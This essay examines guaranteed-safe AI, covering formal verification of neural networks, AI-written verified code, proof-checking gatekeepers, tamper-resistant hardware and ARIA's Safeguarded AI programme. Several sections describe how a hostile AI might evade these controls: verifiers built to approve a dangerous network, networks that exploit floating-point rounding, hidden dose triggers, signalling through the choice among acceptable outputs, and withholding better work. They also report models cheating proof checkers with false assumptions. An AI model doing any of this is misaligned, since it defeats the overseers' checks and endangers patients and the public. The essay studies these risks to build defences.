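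Their definition of containment is also very demanding. The control strategy must block an action when there is reason to predict harm and allow it otherwise, so a cautious gatekeeper that sometimes blocks harmless actions doesn't count, though most people would probably settle for one. The theorem also assumes that the machine has an explicit operation for harming people, which engineers would try to remove. The argument is more convincing for an AI that acts freely in the world, where nobody could correctly sort all its plans into harmful and harmless ones, although the first obstacle there is that nobody can define harm well enough to begin.

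The paper's own example shows that a question can be very hard to answer even when it isn't impossible. A *busy beaver* is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible, for its number of states, before it stops. In 1989 two researchers found a machine with five working states that writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether another five-state machine could write more, because about 40 of them seemed to run forever and nobody had proved that they did. No general method can settle all such questions, but in 2024, 35 years after the machine was found, an online collaboration settled this one with a proof in Rocq.

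### Whether a missing proof means a flaw

Tegmark and Omohundro make the bold claim that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way. They infer this from Gödel's completeness theorem and the fact that even the largest computer has a finite number of states. According to the theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying some axioms can be proved from those axioms.

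If no proof exists, the theorem guarantees that the property fails in some structure that satisfies the axioms, but that structure may not be the real machine. For example, if the hospital forgets to state that the pump's record of past doses starts at zero, nobody can prove the 10 ml limit, even though the real pump never breaks it. This is because the axioms also fit an imaginary pump whose record starts with a dose of −5 ml, and that pump could command 15 ml at once.

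The argument does work if the axioms describe a finite machine completely, including its starting state and every possible step. One could then list every state the machine can reach, and the list would either include a state that violates the property or prove that none does. But a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. A clever invariant can replace a list of that size with a few lines, as it did for the pump, but there is no guarantee that every safe program has a short proof. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that none exists, let alone that the program has a flaw.

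Even a real flaw may be useless to an attacker. Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. If this means that nobody can get in unless they were given the key, it is false of any computer that accepts a key, because an intruder might guess it. But if the key is 256 random bits, each guess has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of success, and an AI making a trillion trillion guesses a second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years on average. The useful theorem is therefore an upper bound on the intruder's chance of success.

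Part of the argument holds despite these objections. Without a proof, the people relying on a system can't tell whether it is safe or has a flaw that a capable AI will find before they do. This is a good reason to prefer designs that come with proofs, but it doesn't show that every design without one can be broken.

### How to prove something about a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with fixed numbers, so people can try to prove things about it as they would about any other program. In the simplest common type, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. A verifier receives the network, a region of possible inputs and a condition on the outputs, and must either prove that no input in the region breaks the condition or find one that does.

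Suppose a hospital has trained a tiny network with two neurons, h₁ and h₂, to choose a single dose in millilitres from a patient's pain score s, which can be anything from 0 to 10:

*h₁ = max(0, s − 2)*

*h₂ = max(0, s − 6)*

*dose = h₁ − h₂*

The hospital wants a proof that the dose is never above 5 ml. There are several ways to look for one.

The interval method bounds each neuron separately. Since s is at most 10, h₁ lies between 0 and 8 and h₂ between 0 and 4, so the dose lies between 0 − 4 = −4 and 8 − 0 = 8. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove that the dose stays within the limit, because 8 is above it. The upper bound combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂ as if they could occur together, although both neurons depend on the same score.

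*Straight lines.* Between 0 and 10, h₁ is never above the line 0.8s, and h₂ is never below the line 0.8(s − 6). The dose is therefore at most

*0.8s − 0.8(s − 6) = 4.8 ml*

which proves the limit. The lines keep track of the score, so it cancels out. The slope of the second line matters. With a slope of zero, the bound would have been 8 ml again.

Each of the two neurons is either off (zero) or on, which gives four cases. If s is at most 2, both are off and the dose is 0. If s is between 2 and 6, only h₁ is on, and the dose is s − 2, which is at most 4. If s is above 6, both are on, and the dose is (s − 2) − (s − 6) = 4. The fourth case, with only h₂ on, is impossible. The highest dose is therefore exactly 4 ml.

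Splitting into cases gives an exact answer, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Interval and line bounds are quick to compute but may be too loose. The best tools start with lines, adjust the slopes to tighten the bound, and split a neuron into cases only where the bound is still too loose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this combination won the field's annual contest again in 2026.

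No trick is likely to make the exponential growth go away for every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a huge range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The reason is that a network can encode a logical puzzle. Recall the puzzle with two statements, x and y, and four conditions that no choice of x and y can meet. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "x or y" becomes a neuron,

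*max(0, 1 − x − y)*

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The other conditions become similar neurons, and a few more neurons detect any input that lies between 0 and 1. Now let the output be 1 minus the sum of the condition neurons. An allowed input can make the output reach 1 only if it meets every condition, so verifying that the output always stays below 1 is the same task as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

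The 2026 competition tested the verifiers themselves on a hundred such networks, half built from solvable puzzles and half from unsolvable ones. The designer knew the right answers in advance, so it is possible to spot a verifier's mistakes, but the organisers have not yet used such answers in scoring.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One set of networks in the competition sorts small photographs into ten categories. One of these networks classifies 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove for 66% of test images that the answer would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57% and 35%.

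### From 13,000 parameters to a trillion

The competition's networks vary enormously in size, measured by the number of parameters (the numbers fixed by training), and so do the properties:

| Network | Parameters | What a proof would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets certain rules over ranges of five inputs |
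| Cut-down vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A small image keeps its label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | A photograph keeps its label after slight changes to some or all of its pixels |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Tools have improved greatly on the aircraft networks, where some proofs originally took days or never finished and the time limit is now about two minutes each. But the 94% rate depends on which problems people submit, and they choose problems that somebody has a chance of solving within the time limit.

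In an early talk, Tegmark put the size of a large language model at about a trillion parameters, which is about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 has and more than ten million times as many as the vision transformers have. The transformers are the fairer comparison because language models have the same basic design. To make verification practical, researchers had to reduce the vision transformers to two or three layers and replace one of the standard components, and the resulting networks label only about 60% of images correctly. Some researchers have begun working towards methods for large GPT models.

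The limited properties that can be proved are an even bigger problem than the network sizes. A proof that one photograph keeps its label doesn't apply to the next photograph. Language makes this harder. In the sentence filter, a large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that reads those numbers. To define the input region, researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence and drew the smallest box around their numbers. A proof covers every point in the box but not paraphrases that fall outside it, and it relies on the large model translating sentences into numbers correctly.

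Proving that a chatbot never helps anyone build a weapon would require a formal description of every answer that would help, and a faster verifier wouldn't provide one.

### Trusting the verifier

The tools also make mistakes. The competition recorded one incorrect result for the winner and 94 for the fourth-placed tool. Another tool had 955, which its author attributes largely to a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. When tools disagree, the organisers require a checkable counterexample before accepting that a property fails. They require no comparable evidence that a property holds, so a false claim of safety is likely to go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

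In the arrangement that the independence claim describes, an untrusted program finds the proof and a small trusted program checks it, but here the same large program does the searching and outputs the result, so people have to trust all of it. Ladner and colleagues want to require checkable proofs eventually, and several groups are working on ways to produce them.

Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, was written by its developers in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It proved 1,947 properties, only 35 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results. This is strong evidence that AI can contribute a lot to verification. But a hostile AI could have written a verifier that approves one particular dangerous network, and an excellent record on other networks would have made people more willing to trust that approval. If the tool had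 to produce checkable proofs, people could check its results without trusting whoever wrote it.

A second problem, which affects even a verifier without bugs, is that proofs about networks often treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, because the computer can't store 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it to 10¹⁶. The same sum rearranged as (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give different answers on different machines.

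*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used floating-point errors to find cases in which two verifiers were unsound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit details of how the machine running them does arithmetic, such as the order and precision of its operations. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A hostile generator could use the same method to supply a network that passes verification and then misbehaves on the customer's chips.

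A proof could account for rounding by verifying the network for the exact arithmetic of one machine, or for every order in which a machine might add the numbers. But Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computation. The competition's organisers now run every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment. This makes the results reproducible, but they acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still depend on how a machine runs the network.

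### Leaving the network unproved

Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid most of these difficulties by not deploying the network. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they are good at learning, and that this advantage ends with training. Once a network has discovered a good method, ordinary code could carry it out just as efficiently, and people could prove things about the code.

A language model could write that code, or a second AI could study the trained network and extract the method, as Tegmark's group did with a network that had learned to add. Addition is an unusually favourable case because people already knew a short program for it and could easily specify the right answer. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that machine-learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. If a network's skill at translation consists of millions of small regularities,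 a program that captures them all may be as hard to understand as the network. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI may need at least AGI-level intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, in which case the method would arrive too late to make the first AGI safe.

A developer can still use the approach for tasks where ordinary code is good enough. The AI writes a program and a proof, and the developer doesn't need to understand the network itself.

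### How often AI can write verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues use the term *vericoding* for having an AI write code from a formal specification and supply whatever the verification software needs to confirm that the code meets it. They contrast this with "vibe coding", where an AI writes code from an informal request and nobody proves anything about it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications. One task is to add two binary numbers given as lists of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to represent the sum of the two numbers.

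They tested nine language models, gave each one five attempts at a task (ten for one especially hard set of tasks), and left out the specifications that had failed their quality checks. The main results were:

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | About 2,300 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus, a tool for the language Rust | About 2,200 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
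| Lean | About 2,400 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus pass most of the logical work to an automated solver, so the AI often has to add only a few hints, such as a loop invariant. In Lean it has to direct more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues also suggest that the models' Lean training was mostly about mathematics, and that they had seen less Verus code than Dafny code. Dafny is more convenient, but anyone who uses it to check the work of an AI they distrust has to trust a large solver, whereas Lean checks a complete proof with a small kernel.

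The models were already improving quickly. On an older test, in which the code is given and the AI only has to get it verified, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later. (The 96% in the paper's abstract combines several models, so it isn't a fair comparison with the earlier figure.)

The checker rejects failed proofs and the AI can try again, so a low success rate such as 27% increases the time and computing power needed but doesn't make the resulting programs less safe. An accepted proof gives the same guarantee whether the model usually fails or always succeeds.

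But the theorem may not be the one people wanted. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of the successes by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. The models' attempts also included cheats, such as adding a false assumption for the verifier to accept, and the researchers wrote software to catch these.

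### What the rates imply about large systems

AI could typically solve these tasks in fewer than 100 lines of code, and success became less likely as solutions got longer. A model's success rate on short tasks is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on something like verifying the seL4 kernel, which took people years.

Multiplying the success rates for each part of a system would underestimate an AI's chance of verifying the whole, because the AI can keep the parts that worked, retry the others, and redesign any part whose proof is too hard. If a system had 100 parts and the AI had an 82% chance of verifying each one, multiplying would give about 2 in a billion, which is only the chance of verifying them all at the first attempt.

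Splitting a proof into parts can also make it much easier to find, as Tegmark and Omohundro point out. If each step offers two choices, a proof of 40 steps is one of about a trillion candidates. Someone who knows what the first 20 steps have to establish can search for each half separately, among about two million candidates in total. But someone first has to work out what that intermediate result is.

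AI has since verified much larger programs than those in the benchmark. In 2026, agents wrote and verified the core of the compression library lean-zip, and Philipp's agents produced entire verified proof checkers. These projects are better evidence about large systems than any success rate on short tasks, but they deal with files and formal rules, which people can specify exactly.

In most of the benchmark's tasks, the AI receives a finished specification for a single function. In a large system, somebody has to decide what each part must guarantee to the others, and a mistake there can make the whole system unsafe even if every part is correct, as happened with the Wi-Fi handshake. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that some AI parts, such as a car's vision system, have no formal specification at all. One proposal is to have software work out what each part needs from its neighbours. Engineers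 would then know how reliable the vision system has to be, but they would still need evidence that it meets that standard.

### Grades between testing and proof

Where a full proof is out of reach, something weaker may still be better than ordinary testing. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
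| 1–3 | Runs tests, from improvised ones to standard sets and randomised templates |
| 4–5 | Uses each result to choose the next input, and at Level 5 also looks at the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Would cover every input if it ran forever, and at Level 7 first looks where failures seem likely |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered after a limited time |
| 9 | Establishes a figure that the true probability of failure can't exceed |
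| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A formal proof that failure is impossible belongs at Level 9, with a bound of zero on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Levels 8 to 10 strong enough for guaranteed safe AI. They don't think a formal proof has to reach Level 10, because people only need to understand the program that checks the proof.

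The hidden trigger in the drug pump's code shows how the levels differ. The code commands 50 ml whenever a nurse requests exactly 7.313 ml. If requests run from 0 to 20 ml in steps of a thousandth, there are 20,001 possible requests, and 10,000 random tests have about a 61% chance of missing the trigger. If the trigger is two particular requests in a row, the chance of missing it is more than 99.99%. A Level 5 verifier that examines the code's internal branches might find the trigger at once, because the number 7.313 appears in the code. The same verifier would have much more trouble with a neural network, where no line of code corresponds to the trigger. A Level 8 verifier could report that it had covered 15,000 of the 20,001 requests, but a hostile author who can predict which requests it will test would put the trigger among the others.

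At Level 9, the bound must be correct relative to the world model. If a proof shows that the code fails only at 7.313 ml, and the probability of a request having that value is at most one in 10,000 under the model, then the probability of failure is at most one in 10,000 per request. Tegmark and Omohundro also call for methods to prove such bounds about programs that involve probabilities.

Some neural network verifiers give a probabilistic result when exact methods are too slow. In the 2026 competition, the tools NNV and n2v could use a statistical method that scales better to larger networks. SobolBox sometimes reported that a property held after searching selected inputs and finding no violation. Its author describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, so they aren't Level 9 bounds.

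A bound on probability holds only if its assumptions about the source of the randomness are true. The pump's figure of one in 10,000 is based on the doses nurses usually request. If the AI that wrote the code can also suggest doses to nurses, it can suggest 7.313 ml, and the figure no longer holds. The bound on guessing a 256-bit key is much more robust, because the randomness comes from the key. If the computer chose the key at random and keeps it secret, an intruder who makes a million guesses is at most a million times as likely to succeed as one who makes a single guess, however intelligent the intruder is.

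## What must be enforced, and what a valid proof leaves the AI free to do

A proof checker can reject faulty code for the drug pump, but this protects nobody if a technician can install the code anyway. The hospital needs a pump that runs only code with an accepted proof. Even then, the AI that writes the code can choose among the many programs that meet the specification.

### How a gatekeeper works

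A *gatekeeper* is a trusted component that lets an AI's output take effect only if the output passes a check. It works in five steps:

1. *Proposal.* The AI sends a program, a design or a single action.
2. *Proof.* The AI also sends a proof that the proposal meets the specification.
3. *Check.* The gatekeeper works out from the proposal what the proof must establish, and runs the proof checker.
4. *Execution.* If the checker accepts the proof, the gatekeeper carries out the proposal.
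5. *Fallback.* If the checker rejects the proof or runs out of time, the gatekeeper does something that engineers have already shown to be safe.

The gatekeeper has to be the only route to the machine, because an AI that can command the pump's motor directly can act without a proof. The gatekeeper also has to execute exactly what it checked. This is difficult with a neural network, because rounding varies between machines. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a plan for building gatekeepers. One of its stretch goals is a tool that packages a verified network so that the deployed version computes exactly the function in the proof.

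Doing nothing is a safe fallback for a DNA synthesiser but not for a moving car. For systems like the car, Dalrymple describes a design with a simple backup controller used only to bring the system to a safe state. Before each action, the gatekeeper must confirm that the backup could still do this afterwards.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 70 metres away. The AI proposes a new action every second, and the backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car therefore needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop.

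- The AI proposes to hold the speed for one second. That would leave 50 metres, which is enough for braking, so the gatekeeper allows it.
- The AI proposes the same again. That would leave only 30 metres, so the gatekeeper refuses and brakes. The car stops 10 metres from the obstacle.

The brakes were sufficient because the gatekeeper had checked a second earlier that they would be. The general proof is by induction. The car starts in a state from which it can stop, and every accepted action leads to another such state, so when the gatekeeper first rejects an action, the backup takes over while the car can still stop. The car therefore avoids the obstacle whatever the AI proposes, even if it proposes nothing.

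The proof still depends on its model of the brakes, which might be wrong on a wet road. Dalrymple therefore also wants a monitor that compares incoming data with the model and reports anomalies. Since the AI can make the car brake at any time by not sending an acceptable proposal, braking has to be safe wherever the car might be. It might not be safe on a motorway, so engineers might need a different fallback there.

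### Provable contracts and secure hardware

If a gatekeeper is only software, anyone who controls the computer can remove it, so Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the check into the hardware. Under their provable contracts, a secure chip would confirm that an action complies with a formal specification before the device could take it. Depending on the contract, the chip might require a digital signature, a proof about a program, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI) would run only programs that came with a proof of compliance.

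Tegmark and Omohundro prefer this to human guards partly because an AGI might persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge of a dangerous facility. But people would still have to write the contracts and occasionally change them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "meta-contracts" to govern the changes, for example by fixing a voting procedure, though an AI might then try to influence the vote.

Someone with the device could also try to open it. A tamper-resistant device has sensors for things like temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields. If they detect an intrusion, the device erases its cryptographic keys (*zeroisation*). If a DNA synthesiser needs its key to unlock its software and identify itself to other machines, it can no longer do either once the key is erased. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest also adding, in some cases, fuses that disable the hardware or a mechanism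 that destroys dangerous materials.

They acknowledge that this creates a new risk, because an attacker who can't take over a device may still be able to make it disable itself. Disabling a hospital pump could be as bad as breaking into it. More sensitive sensors catch more intrusions but cause more false alarms.

Some of these parts existed when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023. Apple's products contained a Secure Enclave, a separate area of the chip that generates random numbers and stores keys, and Intel offered something similar. Devices could already erase their keys, and many groups were developing tamperproof chips. Small proof checkers existed too. But the hardware mainly protects secrets, and a chip can keep a key safe without checking proofs about the programs it runs.

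The rest was a list of research problems. Nobody had a practical formal theory of compliant hardware, or a proof that a set of sensors would detect every physically possible attack. Manufacturing is another difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a chip with a hidden capacitor that a rare instruction gradually charges until it opens a backdoor, so they want provably protected factories and chips that are easier to inspect.

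### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, who also led the work on guaranteed safe AI, wrote its original thesis in 2024. The programme had three parts:

- *Tools.* Researchers would develop a language for world models, specifications and proofs, along with a checker.
- *Machine learning.* One institution would adapt frontier AI to help write the models, find proofs, and train controllers that people could verify.
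- *Applications.* Teams would use the results in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials.

Dalrymple hoped to show, in at least one narrow field, that an AI behind a gatekeeper could outperform existing methods and be more robust. Success might persuade the world to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

In November 2025, just before applications were due to close, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. He would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

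ARIA then dropped its planned second round of applications in physical systems but let the first-round projects finish. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

The two reasons affect the independence claim differently. If ordinary models are becoming good at finding proofs, the claim becomes more useful, because a receiver can get proofs from AI systems that nobody has specially trained or vetted. But if people can obtain dangerous AI without going through a gatekeeper, showing that a gatekeeper works does much less to protect them.

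Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that the £18 million has gone to the tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its tools should let many AI agents write formal proofs in parallel while people concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions. The first application is cybersecurity. Systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup are still planned for later.

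The 2024 plan would have put the AI behind a gate. The 2026 plan has a considerably different aim, and mostly uses AI to strengthen what a hostile AI might attack. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, argues that defenders who only repair known bugs will always lag behind attackers, because each repair takes time to install and closes only one hole. She points to a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA that produced verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break the software.

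In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for such work. It planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams" to build security software with machine-checked proofs and one independent "Red Team" to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the Blue Teams would build for six weeks, the Red Team would attack for one, and everyone would spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), includes the Red Team because a specification may be incomplete and assumptions may fail in deployment. It excludes attacks that rely on deceiving staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

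By late 2026, ARIA had publicised only preparatory results. One first-round team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The first cybersecurity projects were due to start in September. In November ARIA still planned to announce the successful teams in the coming months, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, and was accepting further Blue Team proposals. The programme ends in late 2027.

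### What an AI can choose between

Suppose a gatekeeper works perfectly and nothing gets past it without a valid proof. The AI still decides which of the acceptable outputs to send. If *k* outputs meet the specification, its choice can carry up to

*log₂ k bits*

of information. With 1,024 acceptable programs, that is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The AI could in principle number the programs and use its choice to communicate any number from 0 to 1,023 to someone who knew the numbering. A hundred such choices could carry 1,000 bits. These are upper limits, and an AI whose choice is completely predictable communicates nothing.

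The number of bits measures how much choice the AI has, not how much harm it can do. A single bit is enough for the AI to choose a harmful program if only two programs meet the specification and one of them would injure a patient in a way the specification overlooks. A choice among 1,024 programs may not matter if all of them are harmless and nobody is reading a message in the choice.

The obvious remedy is a tighter specification. Each time people halve the number of acceptable outputs, they remove one bit of the AI's freedom to choose. But they have to write and audit the additional rules, the proofs usually get harder, and some of the excluded outputs would have been good.

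A more drastic remedy is to require a *canonical* output, meaning the specification allows exactly one output for each input. The hospital's original rule permits any pattern of doses that stays within 10 ml an hour. The hospital could instead require each dose to equal the smaller of the request and the remaining allowance. Every program that meets this rule commands the same doses, so the AI can't express anything through them.

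The AI could still choose how to write the program. To remove that freedom as well, the hospital could demand the first acceptable program in alphabetical order, but the AI would have to prove that every earlier program fails, which could be vastly harder than proving that its own works. The first acceptable program might also be extremely slow. Canonical outputs like this are most practical when there are few options. If a hospital has 50 possible rotas, a program can check them in order and take the first that meets the rules.

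Even if only one output is acceptable, the AI can still choose to send it or send nothing, and that choice can carry one bit of information.

### Work that the AI withholds

A safety proof can't make an AI do useful work. If the AI reports that it couldn't find a proof, the checker can't determine whether that's true. The AI might also supply a mediocre program with a valid safety proof and withhold a much better one.

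The specification can require quality as well as safety. For example, a hospital could ask for a delivery route and a proof that no shorter route exists. But proving that a solution is the best possible is often much harder than proving that it is acceptable, and for many tasks nobody can define "best" formally.

In the 2024 online discussion, Omohundro suggested markets of untrusted AI agents as another remedy. The checker rejects unproven work from any of them, so the buyer needs only one agent that is able and willing to do the job. But the buyer has to pay for the competition, and copies of the same model might all hold back for the same reason.

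This limits the practical value of the independence claim. Ammann assumes that AI agents can help a great deal with formal methods without being trusted blindly, but concedes that how much they help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are".

### Outputs that are safe only separately

Suppose a patient has two pumps that deliver the same drug, and each has a proof that it never commands more than 10 ml an hour. Both proofs are valid, but the patient can still receive 20 ml an hour because neither proof limits the combined dose.

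Small risks also add up across separate approvals, just as small errors in a world model add up over many steps. One of Dalrymple's example specifications requires an AI controller to have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If a gatekeeper approved 10,000 controllers that only just met this limit, and their risks were independent, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would harm somebody.

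Engineers can deal with such combinations through *compositional* proofs, in which each part makes a promise that depends on the promises of the others. For the two pumps, the theorems could be:

- Pump A stays within 5 ml an hour this minute if pump B has kept to 5 ml until now.
- Pump B stays within 5 ml an hour this minute if pump A has kept to 5 ml until now.

Each promise relies only on what the other pump has already done, so the reasoning isn't circular. If both have kept their promises so far, both keep them for another minute, so by induction the total never exceeds 10 ml an hour.

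But a patient who needs 8 ml from one pump and none from the other can't have it. The pumps could instead share a record of the total and reserve part of the allowance before each dose. That is more flexible, but the proof now also depends on the record, the network connecting the pumps, and the list of pumps being complete. If a nurse attaches a third pump that doesn't use the record, the theorem no longer covers the patient's total dose.

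For larger systems, constructing a proof of global safety from proofs about the components is still a research problem. It was raised at a December 2023 workshop for ARIA's programme, and Ammann now says the programme's intended products include a library of results on combining models.

### Machines and people outside the scheme

A gatekeeper constrains only the AI systems that run on hardware it controls. Tegmark and Omohundro would introduce gatekeepers first for nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then for GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Eventually, every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that the hardware ran only code with a proof of compliance. They compare this to the approval of new drugs, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically.

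In the 2024 discussion, one participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, so protecting ours would be a partial solution at best. Omohundro agreed that the problem was potentially huge. The designs he has in mind for a lasting peace require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the risk is greatest before that exists. He suggested that rival powers might accept sensor networks that provably reveal nothing unless they detect a specified danger, and that these networks could help enforce a treaty against hidden AI. But he said he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

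He also conceded that replacing today's technology would be very challenging and "may involve great hardship and loss of life". Until it was replaced, older systems not designed for verification would remain vulnerable.

I think this concession matters more than the hidden-infrastructure scenario itself.

Ordinary data centres will currently run an AI without a proof, so it doesn't need a secret facility. A rule that applied only to new GPUs would leave all the existing ones available to run AI without a proof.

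A universal rule would be very difficult politically. Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when annual world output was about $105 trillion. Agreeing on who should be in control may be harder than finding the money. Somebody has to decide which hardware counts as powerful, what its owners may run on it, and who can change the rules. Among other measures, they propose a GPU that stops working unless it receives a steady supply of digital tokens. Whoever issues the tokens could shut down every AI that depends on them. That could be very effective in an emergency, but a government or company that gained control of the system would have enormous power over everyone else. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that a technology company might capture its national government.

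Dalrymple uses a simple game to examine whether rivals would agree to restrict themselves. Two players each choose between safe designs and mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned is worth 1. He assumes a 50% chance of an accident with mainstream AI and 0.6% with safe designs. He also assumes that players who choose safe designs give up about five-sixths of AI's economic benefits for ten years. The expected payoffs to the first player are:

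| First player's choice | Other player chooses safe designs | Other player chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe designs | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the other. An agreement to use safe designs could therefore hold once both had joined, but neither would want to go first. The result also depends on how dangerous the players believe mainstream AI is. If the chance of an accident were below about 34%, with the other assumptions unchanged, each player would gain by breaking the agreement even if the other kept it.

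Defensive software doesn't need such an agreement. A verified firewall protects a water company even if no other company installs one, so the company has good reason to buy it whatever rival countries do. This makes ARIA's current plan much easier to adopt than a rule for all powerful hardware. However, a firewall can't stop an AI that causes harm by another route.
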